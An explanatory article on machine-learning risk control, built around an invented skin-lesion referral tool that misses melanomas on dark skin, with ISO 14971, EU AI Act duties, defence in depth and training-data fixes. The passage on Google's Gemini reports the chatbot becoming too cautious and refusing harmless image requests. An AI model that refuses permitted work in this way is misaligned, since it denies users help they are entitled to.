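# Combining dataset fixes and guardrails to control a single machine-learning hazard

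## The hazard, its causes and the terms used

A machine-learning system is software that learns its behaviour from examples. Its makers collect training data, such as photographs labelled with the right answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's answers fit those examples. Such a system can work well overall and still have one failure that hurts people. Often no single measure removes that failure, so the makers combine changes to the training data, checks around the model and limits on what the system may do. The terms for this work come mostly from safety engineering, and people use several of them loosely.

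In this invented example, a company sells a tool to family doctors. The doctor photographs a mole or other skin lesion, and the tool returns either "refer", meaning that a dermatologist should see the patient, or "do not refer". In a year the tool reads 10,000 photographs from patients with dark skin. Of these patients, 50 have melanoma, a skin cancer that can kill once it spreads. The tool returns "refer" for 35 of them and wrongly returns "do not refer" for the other 15, or 30%.

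### From cause to harm

The usual definitions come from medicine. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the international standard that manufacturers know by its number, ISO 14971, defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. A *hazardous situation* is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. For one of the 15 patients the chain runs like this:

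1. Cause: the training data held few photographs of dark skin, so the model never learned what an early melanoma looks like there.
2. Hazard: the tool returns "do not refer" for a photograph of a melanoma on dark skin.
3. Hazardous situation: the doctor accepts the answer, and the patient goes home with an untreated melanoma.
4. Harm: the cancer spreads before anyone finds it, and the patient needs harsher treatment or dies.

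Which link in such a chain counts as the hazard is partly a matter of convention. Johner Institute's *Hazard and hazardous situation*, a guide for device manufacturers, discusses a patient who takes the wrong medicine because a software bug put the wrong name on a screen. The bug, the wrong display and the wrong medicine all fit ISO's definition because each is a potential source of harm, and arguments about which one is "the" hazard regularly escalate. Manufacturers can settle the matter by using the term only for the last link before the hazardous situation (the wrong medicine) or only for the device's faulty outward behaviour (the wrong display).

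The outward misbehaviour is the better choice of hazard for the skin-photo tool. Its makers can observe, count and reproduce a wrong "do not refer", whereas they would hear of an untreated melanoma months later, if ever. Johner Institute concedes that a wrong word on a screen does not touch the patient, so the hazardous situation no longer exactly matches ISO's definition. That seems a minor drawback. From here on, "hazard" means a specific way in which the system can fail or be misused.

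The tool's 15 wrong answers a year may harm fewer than 15 patients. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software products that contain machine learning, describes a hazard as necessary for an accident but not sufficient. The doctor may find the lesion suspicious and refer the patient despite the tool's answer. Or the patient may return a month later with a larger mole, and the delay may have done little damage. If *a* is the share of the 15 cases in which the doctor follows the tool, and *b* is the share of those in which the delay makes the outcome worse, then the yearly number of harmed patients is 15 × *a* × *b*. Because *a* and *b* depend on the doctors and the disease, nobody can determine them from the model alone.

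Dividing that number by 10,000 gives the probability of harm per photograph. ISO 14971 defines *risk* as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The harm from a missed melanoma is severe, so even a small probability of it is a serious risk.

ISO 31000, a set of general guidelines on risk management, defines risk differently from ISO 14971, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ERA's *Risk*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency, reproduces the definition's note that the effect can be positive, negative or both. If the company stops offering the tool for dark skin, the risk from these wrong answers disappears in the ISO 14971 sense, but the decision may look like an added risk to the company's sales targets in the ISO 31000 sense.

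ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), the final draft of a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, calls the ISO 31000 definition of risk useful for organisational or business risk management but uses a definition based on harm for healthcare. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard written to support the EU's AI Act, also bases risk on harm, though it covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety. "Risk" below always has this harm-based meaning.

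### Four causes and what can act on them

Scarce training images are only one reason a model might miss a melanoma. Someone may have labelled melanomas as harmless moles in the company's training data, so the model learned the mistake. Or the doctor's hand may shake while taking the photograph, blurring the detail needed to identify the melanoma.

The remaining cause, a doctor trusting the tool too much, acts later in the chain. It raises *a*, the share of wrong answers that somebody acts on, without adding any wrong "do not refer" answers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this tendency to trust AI outputs without enough scrutiny "automation bias" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI. ISO published a machine-learning guide for medical device makers in June 2026. According to NSF's review of the guide, *Medical device manufacturers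 working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), its most useful part is a 15-row table of hazards, event sequences, harms and possible controls, which covers data quality, bias and overtrust.

A *risk control* is any measure that removes a hazard or lowers its risk. *Elimination* makes the hazard impossible, as when a tool avoids wrong answers for dark skin by giving no answer. *Mitigation* lowers the probability or severity of harm while the hazard remains. Standards such as CEN-CENELEC's draft rank controls in a hierarchy, so the makers cannot treat the options as equals.

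Most of the practical work goes into two kinds of measure. A *dataset fix* adds, removes, relabels or reweights training examples to change what the model learns. A *guardrail* is a check outside the model that blocks, corrects or redirects its inputs or outputs while it runs. The company can also set rules for the people who use the tool.

| Cause | Dataset fix | Guardrail | Rules and training for doctors |
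|---|---|---|---|
| Few training images of dark skin | Yes: add such images | Partly: send these patients to a dermatologist, though the model stays as weak as before | Partly: warn doctors that the tool is weak on dark skin |
| Wrong labels | Yes: check and correct them | Partly: a second check can catch some wrong answers if it does not rest on the same labels | Hardly: doctors never see the labels |
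| Blurred photographs | Partly: add blurred examples, though training cannot restore lost detail | Yes: reject the photograph and ask for another | Partly: teach staff to take sharper ones |
| Doctor trusts the tool too much | No | Partly: ask for the doctor's own judgement before showing the answer | Yes: let the tool add a referral but never cancel one |

The table leaves out the option of withdrawing the tool for dark skin altogether. Doing so would deal with every row, but it would also remove whatever help the tool gives with the 35 melanomas it gets right.

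Except for withdrawal, no column has a "yes" in every row. For example, adding photographs of dark skin does not stop a doctor from trusting a wrong answer, and a blur check does not correct wrong labels. The company also does not know how many of the 15 misses came from each cause. Three causes can easily occur together in one patient's case: a slightly blurred picture, a type of lesion that was rare in the training data, and a busy doctor who accepted the answer without question.

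### Why "bias" and "inaccuracy" are too vague

"Inaccuracy" is too broad a name for the skin-photo tool's hazard because it covers both missed melanomas and false alarms, in which the tool refers a harmless mole, causing the patient some worry and taking up a clinic appointment. Missed melanomas also have little effect on accuracy. The tool's 15 misses in 10,000 photographs lower its accuracy by only 0.15 of a percentage point. A useless tool that returned "do not refer" for every photograph would miss every melanoma and still be right 9,950 times, an accuracy of 99.5%. Makers who set out to reduce inaccuracy could therefore cut false alarms and report a better figure while missing more melanomas than before.

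"Bias" sounds more specific but has a similar defect. The draft of ISO's machine-learning guide defines it as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups in comparison to others". Suppose the tool misses more melanomas on dark skin than on light. The makers could remove this bias by making the tool worse on light skin, but the same 15 patients would still go home with melanoma. The definition also includes helpful differences, such as when a tool deliberately refers dark-skinned patients more readily because it misses more of their melanomas.

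A usable hazard statement names the output, the input and the patients. For example, the tool returns "do not refer" for a photograph of a melanoma on dark skin. Anyone with the biopsy results can check whether this happened in a given case. It happened in 15 of 50 cases, so a proposed control can be tested by whether it lowers that number.

A hazard can be defined too narrowly. Johner Institute describes risk files that list the same hazard as "lack of biocompatibility", "toxic materials", "neurotoxic substances" and "botulinum toxin", and advises against splitting a hazard unless the parts cause different harms or need different measures. Melanoma on the left forearm does not need its own entry, but melanoma on the sole of the foot might if the model needed separate photographs to learn it. Published guidance also leaves the makers to quantify hazards themselves. NSF criticises ISO's guide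 for identifying concerns but rarely quantifying them or explaining how to measure them.

### Why a learned system needs several layers

A *layer* is one risk control among several that act on the same hazard. The table shows that the hazard has different causes, which is one reason to use more than one layer. Another reason is the way learned systems acquire their behavior.

A program that calculates a drug dose from a patient's weight follows a written rule, so a reviewer can check the code against that rule, find the wrong line and correct it. The skin-photo tool has only its labelled examples, because nobody wrote down a rule for what melanoma looks like in a photograph. *Safety* describes learned models as having no meaningful functional specification. No line in the tool contains the mistake about dark skin. The makers can change the examples and train again, but this may change the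 tool's answers on every kind of skin, so they have to measure the results.

Testing cannot close that gap. Even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels, far cruder than a phone photo, has 2^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 3,000 digits. That count exaggerates the difficulty, because nearly all of these versions are noise that no doctor would ever send. The main difficulty is images that look almost alike. *Safety* formally defines a model *f* as robust at an image *x* if *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′) for every image *x*′ within some small distance ε of *x*. A model that can return two answers has a boundary between them, and images close to the boundary fail this condition. A slightly darker or tilted photograph of the same mole can then get the other answer. Verifying the condition for a single image often takes as much computing as several thousand runs of the model, which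 is too much for routine use in a clinic.

Ordinary programs also have too many possible inputs to test, but their makers can reason from the specification to the untested cases. The makers of the skin-photo tool have nothing comparable. Bengio and colleagues report that, for general-purpose AI, performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, which they call an "evaluation gap".

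*Safety* advises treating every learned model as an unreliable component and building safety into the system around it. The chapter uses an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson about a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make a burst less likely, but if the tank does burst, it may do so at a higher pressure and cause more damage. A valve that releases gas in time prevents the burst even if the walls are thin. Better training data is like the thicker walls, and a guardrail is like the valve.

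The comparison makes guardrails look somewhat better than they are. Pressure is easy to measure, so a valve can be set to open at a known value. The skin-photo tool has no way to measure whether an answer is wrong, so a guardrail has to rely on indirect signs such as blur. Better data is therefore still needed, because the more melanomas the model recognises, the fewer the guardrail has to catch.

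### Defence in depth

*Defence in depth* means using several layers of protection so that if one fails, the others still prevent harm. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) contrasts it with a "unitary model" of AI safety, the search for one extremely dependable technique. The paper prefers layers, arguing that no single technique guarantees enough safety.

The best-known version of the idea is the Swiss cheese model, which the British psychologist James Reason proposed in 1990, according to *Influencing factors of sports tourism safety accidents in Tibet, China*, one of many accident studies that apply it. Reason compared the barriers in a complex organisation to slices of Swiss cheese standing one behind the other. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that each slice has holes that open and close at random, and that harm reaches the patient when the holes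 happen to line up. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* divides the holes into what Reason called active failures, which are errors by people at the front line, and latent failures, which result from management decisions or flawed design. In the skin-photo example, a hurried doctor who accepts a wrong answer commits an active failure. The decision, made perhaps years earlier by someone who never met a patient, to train on whatever photographs were cheapest to get would be a latent failure.

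Suppose there are three controls: a retrained model, a blur check and the doctor's own look at the lesion. A melanoma then goes undetected only if the model misses it, the photograph passes the blur check and the doctor follows the model's answer. The risk that remains with all the controls in place is the *residual risk*, which will not be zero.

Reason's picture treats the holes as randomly placed, which is doubtful for a learned system. Suppose the company buys a second model to check the first, and both learned from the same few photographs of dark skin. The holes in the two slices then line up. Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which layers fail for the same reason. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safeguards for AI systems that learn to predict their surroundings, warns that defence in depth is "not simple duplication". It recommends layers that rely on partly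 independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted component cannot defeat them all.

Bengio and colleagues write that current techniques for managing AI risk have flaws, but that layering them can offer "much stronger protection". Their layers include organisational and societal measures as well as technical ones, and they compare the combination to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together limit an infection that none of them stops alone. The technical layers they describe are a model trained to behave safely, filters on its inputs and outputs, and a monitor. They also call the limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses a key challenge for policymakers, so the size of the gain from layering is uncertain. Their report covers general-purpose AI, so it supports the principle of layering for a narrow tool like the skin-photo one but gives no numbers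 for it.

They also say that defence in depth mainly addresses accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may play a smaller part against systemic risks, by which they mean risks from the widespread use of capable AI across society and the economy, such as effects on employment or on people's ability to make their own choices. The skin-photo tool could create a small-scale version of such a risk. Family doctors who rely on it for ten years may lose the habit of examining moles closely. This would weaken the doctor's own examination as a safeguard, and a guardrail would have nothing to block because nothing goes wrong with any single photograph.

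## Choosing between removing the hazard and reducing its risk

Before it chooses any controls, the company behind the skin-photo tool needs to decide how many missed melanomas it would accept. If it waits for the test results, it can set the limit at whatever its controls achieved. In the invented example, family doctors working without the tool miss 10 of the 50 melanomas that occur each year in patients with dark skin, while the tool misses 15. The company sets its limit at 5 a year.

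The limit counts every melanoma that goes undetected, whether the tool or the doctor missed it. If it counted only the tool's wrong answers, the company could meet it by switching the tool off, and 10 patients a year would still go home with an untreated melanoma.

### Setting the acceptable level

No standard specifies the number 5. ISO 14971 requires medical device makers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the levels, and CEN-CENELEC's draft takes the same approach for AI systems. Under ISO 14971, the criteria for a product's overall residual risk can differ from those for a single hazard. The company could therefore meet its limit for missed melanomas and still conclude that false alarms and other failures make the tool's overall risk unacceptable.

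The EU's AI Act implies that makers should set thresholds before they settle on risk-management measures. Article 9 requires them to test a system to identify the most suitable measures, and to test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand. The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the wording as of 27 July 2026.

Makers use several tests to decide how far to reduce a risk. One, from safety engineering, is *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP: a maker keeps reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann uses ALARP to explain the Act's structure. The Act bans systems whose risks are intolerable and leaves systems with negligible risks almost unregulated. High-risk systems, such as many medical ones, fall in between, and their makers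 may sell them once the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

Suppose the company considers sending every patient with dark skin to a dermatologist. That could take 10,000 appointments a year and would find at most the 10 melanomas that family doctors miss on their own. To reject the idea under ALARP, the company would have to show that the burden is grossly out of proportion to the benefit of catching ten cancers early, not just somewhat larger.

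Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, reducing risks "as far as possible" means reducing them as much as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. The definition does not mention the manufacturer's costs, and the 2012 European edition of ISO 14971 explained that the phrase ruled out economic considerations. The 10,000 appointments would still matter if they delayed other patients' treatment, because that delay is itself a harm. Teichmann treats "as far as possible" in the AI Act as another name for ALARP. That reading is convenient for manufacturers, but a company that sells a medical device should not rely on it.

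*Comparison with current practice* can mean comparing the tool with what happens without it. This gives a ceiling of 10 missed melanomas, since any more would leave patients worse off than having no tool. It can also mean comparing the tool with what other competent makers achieve, known as the state of the art. CEN-CENELEC's draft defines this as generally accepted good practice, which need not include the latest research. Teichmann points out that the acceptable residual risk shrinks as methods improve, so a limit of 5 might be too lax in a few years if rival tools miss only 2 by then.

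Current practice is a weak guide when it is poor. The doctors' 10 misses may partly reflect medical training that rarely showed them melanoma on dark skin, and a tool that only matched their performance would preserve the problem. ISO also observes that people judge a risk differently when exposure seems involuntary or when the risk falls on a vulnerable group. These are reasons for the company to choose 5 misses instead of 10, but they do not show that 5 is the right number rather than 4 or 6.

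Under ALARP, the company must keep reducing the risk where reasonably practicable, even after it meets the limit. If a cheap change would reduce the misses from 5 to 3, the company has to make it.

### The order of preference in ISO 14971 and the AI Act

Once the maker has a limit, both ISO 14971 and the AI Act prefer some kinds of control to others.

| Preference | ISO 14971 | Article 9(5) of the AI Act | Skin-photo example |
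|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Inherently safe design and manufacture | Eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible | Add photographs of dark skin to the training data, or withdraw the tool for dark skin |
| Protection | Protective measures in the device or the manufacturing process | Mitigation and control measures, where appropriate, for risks that the maker cannot eliminate | Reject blurred photographs |
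| Information | Safety information and, where appropriate, training for users | Information and, where appropriate, training for the organisations that use the system | Warn doctors that the tool is weak on dark skin |

The order reflects how much each kind of control depends on other things going right. A design change works even if the doctor is tired. A blur check works only if blur is the problem, and a warning works only if the doctor reads it, remembers it and acts on it.

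The list in ISO 14971 is explicitly in order of priority. The AI Act requires makers to "ensure" all three items on its list, and their order is implied mainly by the words "risks that cannot be eliminated" in the item on protective measures. The Act also puts elimination and reduction in the same item, so a dataset fix that halves the misses and a complete withdrawal of the tool both count as design, with neither ranked above the other.

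It is more sensible to read "technically feasible" as a duty to take the design measures that would work, up to the point where the residual risk is acceptable, than as a duty to eliminate risk wherever possible. Switching a system off is always technically feasible, so under the stricter reading no high-risk system could stay on the market. Article 9(5) requires the residual risk to be acceptable for each hazard and for the system overall.

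It is less clear whether cost can make a measure infeasible. The phrase does not mention money. Teichmann brings cost in through ALARP and through Article 9(4), under which makers should strike an "appropriate balance" when carrying out the Act's requirements. *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2023) cites earlier work by Fraser and Bello y Villarino that favoured weighing costs against benefits when judging residual risk. The company would have a stronger case for rejecting a design measure if it recorded a technical reason, such as a shortage of photographs of early melanoma on dark skin, than if it recorded only the price.

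Article 9(3) covers only risks that the maker can reasonably reduce or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information. It does not cover a shortage of dermatologists in a patient's region, even though the shortage makes every late referral more dangerous.

"Combined application" in Article 9(4) refers to applying the Act's requirements for high-risk systems together, and a maker must consider how these requirements interact. Besides risk management, Schuett lists requirements for data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Teichmann gives the example of a measure against bias that affects accuracy. In the skin-photo tool, new training photographs added under the data requirement could change the accuracy on light skin, and a prominent warning could change how carefully doctors check the tool's answers.

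The paragraph does not prescribe a calculation or a test of all the layers together. But a dataset fix falls under the data requirement and the doctor's check under human oversight, so a company that takes the duty seriously will examine how its layers affect one another.

Schuett describes Article 9 as a backup for cases where a system meets all the Act's other requirements but still carries too much risk. It requires the maker to find that risk and deal with it. Schuett was analysing the 2021 proposal, but the final text has the same basic structure.

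### When the duties apply

The Article 9 duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates for high-risk systems:

- 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes as stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education.
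- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

The later date applies to medical devices. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* explains that the Omnibus took AI in machinery out of the high-risk rules but left medical devices in. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the previous date for these products was 2 August 2027. The skin-photo tool would fall under the high-risk rules if medical device law required an outside body to assess it, as that law normally does for software that informs a diagnosis.

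The European Commission may still reduce these duties, because the Omnibus lets it limit particular AI Act requirements where a product law already protects people equally well. Medical device law is on the list of laws that could qualify. Article 9(10) also allows a maker to combine the Act's risk management with the procedures it already follows under another EU law, so the maker does not need separate processes for ISO 14971 and the AI Act.

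CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, prEN 18228, is meant to turn Article 9 into a working procedure. CEN-CENELEC sent it to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. The German edition appeared on 11 September 2026 and is open for public comment until 11 November. The draft's clauses cover setting acceptability criteria for individual and overall residual risk, the hierarchy of risk control, and checking that the chosen controls work. An annex covers objective evidence for the criteria.

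The draft standard has no legal effect so far. Schuett explains that if a maker follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised, authorities presume that it has met the corresponding duties. This "presumption of conformity" does not apply to a draft, and CEN-CENELEC warns that the text may change without notice. The company can use its structure now but should expect to revise its files when the final version appears.

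### A ranking that starts outside the model

A white paper from the University of York tentatively ranks controls for machine-learning systems differently, with conventional engineered controls outside the model first and changes inside the model fourth. Retraining on better data is a change inside the model, so a dataset fix ranks low on this list, even though it can count as design under Article 9(5).

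The two orders serve different aims. ISO 14971 and the AI Act favour removing a danger at its source, because then no one has to guard against it. The York ranking makes most sense as an order of how easily a maker can show that a control works. For example, the company could add a rule that the tool may add a referral but never cancel one that the doctor has already decided on. The rule takes a few lines of ordinary code, which an engineer can read and test for every case. The engineer can't check a retrained model this way, and with 50 melanomas a year the company has few cases on which to measure the result of retraining.

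Removing the hazard at its source deserves priority when the maker knows the source and can confirm that it is gone. For example, dermatologists can check labels against biopsy results and correct the wrong ones. A check outside the model would struggle to catch the mistakes that wrong labels cause, because they would look like ordinary confident answers. The York order deserves priority when failure is severe and there is little evidence that a change inside the model works, as when a company has collected a few hundred new photographs but can't show that they fix the problem.

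The company can follow both orders by using the legal order to decide what to attempt and the York order to guide how much it relies on each control when it claims that the tool is safe. Under the legal order, it should improve the training data even though the gain is hard to prove. If retraining then seems to cut the misses from 15 to 6 but the test was small, the company should claim a smaller reduction and look for outside controls to make up the difference.

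A recent EU rule lists both kinds of measure without ranking them. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, if that is the system's purpose or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the maker lacks adequate safeguards. The regulation gives data cleaning, refusal training, runtime prompt guardrails, content filters and usage restrictions as examples of safeguards. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. The law does not require makers to remove the general ability to generate images, even for harm this serious.

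### Removing a function, a cause or a use

People use "removing the hazard" for three different things, and only one of them is elimination in the strict sense.

*Removing a function* means making the system unable to produce the dangerous output. For example, the company could make the tool return no answer for patients with dark skin. *Removing a cause* means correcting one reason for the failure, such as wrong labels. The tool can still return "do not refer" for a melanoma because of blur or too few training images, so the hazard remains and this counts as mitigation. *Excluding a use* means telling people not to use the system in certain cases, although it can still run in those cases.

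Excluding a use takes the least effort of the three options, and its effect is the easiest to overestimate. If the instructions exclude dark skin but the tool still gives a result, a busy doctor may photograph the mole anyway. The AI Act requires providers to consider such "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and Teichmann's examples include an operator who uses a system on patients outside its intended scope. He argues that the provider should respond with design safeguards, usage limits or at least warnings. CEN-CENELEC's draft defines a system's intended purpose partly by its promotional materials, so an exclusion in the manual would conflict with a brochure that showed the tool being used on every patient.

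Removing a function may also fail to remove the hazard completely. To withhold an answer for dark skin, the tool must first recognise it, and that check can fail. If the check overlooked 5% of patients with dark skin, it would let through about 2.5 of their 50 melanomas a year. At the present miss rate of 30%, the tool would wrongly clear about 0.75 of these a year, or three every four years. The company could avoid this by withdrawing the tool entirely, but then patients with light skin would lose it too.

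In one well-known case, Google removed a function from Google Photos. In 2015 a software developer reported that the app had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and blocked the label. When *Wired* tested the app in 2018 with a large collection of animal pictures, searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing. The *New York Times* repeated the test in 2023 and found that the app still could not find gorillas or other primates, though it found cats and kangaroos. A Google spokesman told the newspaper that the benefit of these labels did not outweigh the risk of harm.

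This removal was unusually clean because the app chose from a list of labels and could not apply one that Google had blocked. Users could no longer search their own pictures for apes and monkeys, but this mattered to few people other than primatologists. However, the block did not teach the model to tell people from gorillas, so the same weakness could still cause errors with other labels. It also removed a reason to correct the cause, and the seemingly temporary measure was still in place eight years after the complaint.

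In the second case, users found in February 2024 that Google's chatbot, Gemini, generated historically false pictures, such as Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms of 1943. Google stopped it from generating any images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

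The pause blocked far more than the faulty pictures, including illustrations of a present-day teacher or a family at dinner. In August 2024 Google announced an improved image model and began to restore images of people, starting with paying users. It kept some restrictions, including a ban on photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. Gemini's later image tools create and edit pictures of people, so the general pause is over.

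Few users missed the gorilla label, so Google had little reason to restore it. Many people wanted pictures of people, however, and Google had a strong commercial reason to bring that feature back. A company that removes a function "for now" should therefore decide at the start what would lead it to restore the function, particularly if the people who lose it have little influence over the company.

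### Withdrawing the tool for dark skin

The company can now compare withdrawal with its limit. The figures below assume that doctors follow every answer the tool gives and that dermatologists recognise every melanoma they see, which is optimistic.

| Option for patients with dark skin | Tool's wrong "do not refer" answers per year | Melanomas missed per year | Within the limit of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
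| Keep the tool as it is | 15 | 15 | No |
| Withdraw it, and doctors decide alone | 0 | 10 | No |
| Withdraw it and refer everyone | 0 | 0 | Yes, at a cost of up to 10,000 appointments |
| Keep it with controls that meet the limit | 5 or fewer | 5 or fewer | Yes |

Withdrawing the product eliminates the hazard, but doctors working without it miss 10 cancers, twice the limit. A company that looked only at its own product would overlook those missed cancers and consider the withdrawal a complete success.

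Withdrawal is still better than leaving the tool as it is, since 10 missed melanomas are fewer than 15. That comparison depends on how often doctors follow the tool. If they follow a share *a* of its 15 wrong answers and always act on its advice to refer, they miss 15 × *a* melanomas. The tool is then no worse than withdrawal if *a* is two-thirds or less. It meets the limit if *a* is one-third or less, which means doctors must overrule at least 10 of the 15 wrong answers. A company should not assume this without evidence from real surgeries.

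The choice is harder if the controls reduce the number of missed melanomas to 7. The tool would still fail the limit, but withdrawing it would result in three more missed melanomas a year than using it. A strict reading of the limit would nevertheless keep it off the market. Under ISO 14971, if a residual risk exceeds the criteria and further control is not practicable, the maker may examine whether the device's benefits outweigh the risk. Article 9(5) of the AI Act has no separate step of this kind. It requires that the residual risk be judged acceptable, though Teichmann's reading allows the system's usefulness to count in that judgement.

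The company could show that it has tried the remaining practicable controls, publish the reason for an exception to the limit of 5 and set a date for meeting that limit. It should not quietly raise the limit to 7. If a company could raise the limit whenever it fell short, the limit would never require it to improve its controls.

### A procedure for deciding

The company can work through the choice in five steps.

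1. **Judge how severe one failure could be and whether anyone could reverse it.** A company can correct an insulting photo label within hours, although the insult remains. A melanoma that has spread may be beyond treatment. The more severe and permanent the harm, the stronger the evidence the company needs before it keeps the function.

2. **Measure the lost benefit against what people would do without the system.** The skin-photo tool finds 35 of the 50 melanomas, which sounds like a large benefit to give up. Doctors alone find 40. On these figures, patients with dark skin lose nothing overall if the company withdraws the present version. A version that found 45 would change the answer.

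3. **Follow the harm to wherever it moves.** Withdrawal moves the errors from the tool to the doctor. Referring everyone moves the burden to dermatology clinics, where patients with more urgent lesions may wait longer. Filtering dangerous material out of training data can likewise take away useful abilities. The company should count these effects in the same unit as its limit, here missed melanomas, wherever it can.

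4. **Decide how far to trust the layers that would remain.** Only results from tests should count, and a control that fails for the same reason as another should not count twice. Photographs that the company plans to collect next year do not protect anyone this year. If the company has no good evidence about its layers, it should compare the options as though the layers were not there.

5. **Compare each option with the limit and choose.** If removal meets the limit and little of value goes with it, removal is the better choice, as it was for the gorilla label. If the function is valuable and tested controls meet the limit, the company can keep it with those controls. If no practicable option meets the limit, the company should take the least harmful one for the time being and write down what would have to change.

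Referring everyone would meet the limit in the skin-photo example, but suppose the clinics can take far fewer than 10,000 extra patients a year. The company must then choose between keeping the present tool, with 15 missed melanomas, and withdrawing it, with 10. It withdraws the tool for dark skin, tells doctors why, and will bring it back only if tests show that no more than 5 in 50 melanomas would go undetected. The company also has to find a new source of training photographs, because doctors will no longer be using the tool on the patients whose pictures it needs most.

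## Changing the training data

The company has withdrawn the skin-photo tool for patients with dark skin and needs a better model before it can bring the tool back. Changing the data takes four steps: find the gap or content causing the failure, choose a fix that addresses it, retrain the model, and check the results for both the patients the fix was meant to help and everyone else.

Before the company starts, it has to set aside test photographs, with biopsy results, from patients who appear nowhere in the training data. If the same mole is in both sets, the model can pass the test by recognising the mole.

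### Finding what the data lacks

The search starts with the 15 missed melanomas. For each one, the company can count how many training photographs show a melanoma on similar skin and the same part of the body. A dermatologist can judge whether each missed melanoma's photograph was sharp enough to show anything useful.

Counting images by skin tone is difficult because few datasets record it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, a review, reports that 2.1% of images have a skin-type label. Most researchers who label skin use the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). The scale was never meant as a general measure of skin tone, and *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* cites doubts about whether two people would assign the same type to the same patient.

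Broad groups can also hide the gap. In *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025), accuracy mostly rose with the number of training images of a similar tone, and people with rare tones risked lower accuracy even within the majority group. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) reports that fairness measures also depend on where researchers draw the lines between groups. A company that counts only "light" and "dark" skin might buy a thousand photographs of medium-brown skin without adding any of the darkest tones.

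The bias may also have a cause other than scarce data. *AI Progress in Skin Lesion Analysis* (2020) says that unbalanced data is often a root cause of bias, but that there may be other causes and finding the cause is hard. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations* suggests that skin diseases may be harder for models to tell apart on darker skin, even with equal numbers of training images.

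The company can cheaply test whether more dark-skin photographs would help by training one model on half of those it already has and another on all of them. If the second model misses clearly fewer melanomas, adding more photographs will probably help further. If the two do about equally well, the company should check the labels and picture quality before paying for more photographs.

### Choosing a fix

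*Collecting examples* addresses missing data. It is the most direct fix but usually the slowest, since melanoma is rare and each photograph needs a biopsy result. The company should also collect photographs of harmless moles on dark skin. If nearly all the new dark-skin photographs show cancer, the model can learn to treat dark skin itself as a sign of melanoma and will then refer almost everyone with dark skin.

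*Synthetic data* means artificial examples, such as pictures from an image generator. These also address missing data, but a generator has the same problem as the classifier because it learns from existing photographs. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* cites evidence that image generators can under-represent dark skin or produce skin images that are unreliable for diagnosis. Simple alterations to real photographs, such as blur or different lighting, are safer because the diagnosis stays the same. They can prepare the model for poor cameras but don't add kinds of melanoma that are missing from the original photographs.

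*Relabelling* corrects wrong labels. According to IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a learning algorithm "inherits the characteristics and imperfections of the input data". For dark skin, those imperfections may come from the experts who label the images. *AI Progress in Skin Lesion Analysis* cites a survey in which 47% of dermatologists reported too little training on, or exposure to, darker skin. A second dermatologist may therefore repeat the first one's mistake, so biopsy results are a better standard where they exist.

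*Reweighting* acts on imbalance, where the right examples are present but the many others drown them out. During training, the algorithm calculates a loss for each example, a number that is large when the model's answer is far from the label, and adjusts the model to lower the average. Reweighting replaces this plain average with a weighted one:

*L* = (*w*₁ℓ₁ + *w*₂ℓ₂ + … + *w*ₙℓₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

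Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i* and *w*ᵢ is its weight. A common choice is *w* = *N* / (*G* × *n*), where *N* is the number of training examples, *G* is the number of groups and *n* is the size of the example's group. Suppose the company has 20,000 training photographs, including 1,000 of dark skin. With two groups, each dark-skin photograph gets a weight of 10 and each light-skin one about 0.53, so the two groups contribute equally to the loss.

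The weights add no new information. If the 1,000 photographs include only 20 melanomas, the model still has only those 20 to learn from, and a wrong label on one of them now counts 19 times as much as a wrong label on light skin. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2021), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, found that even the best robust training methods could not correct the bias without diverse training images.

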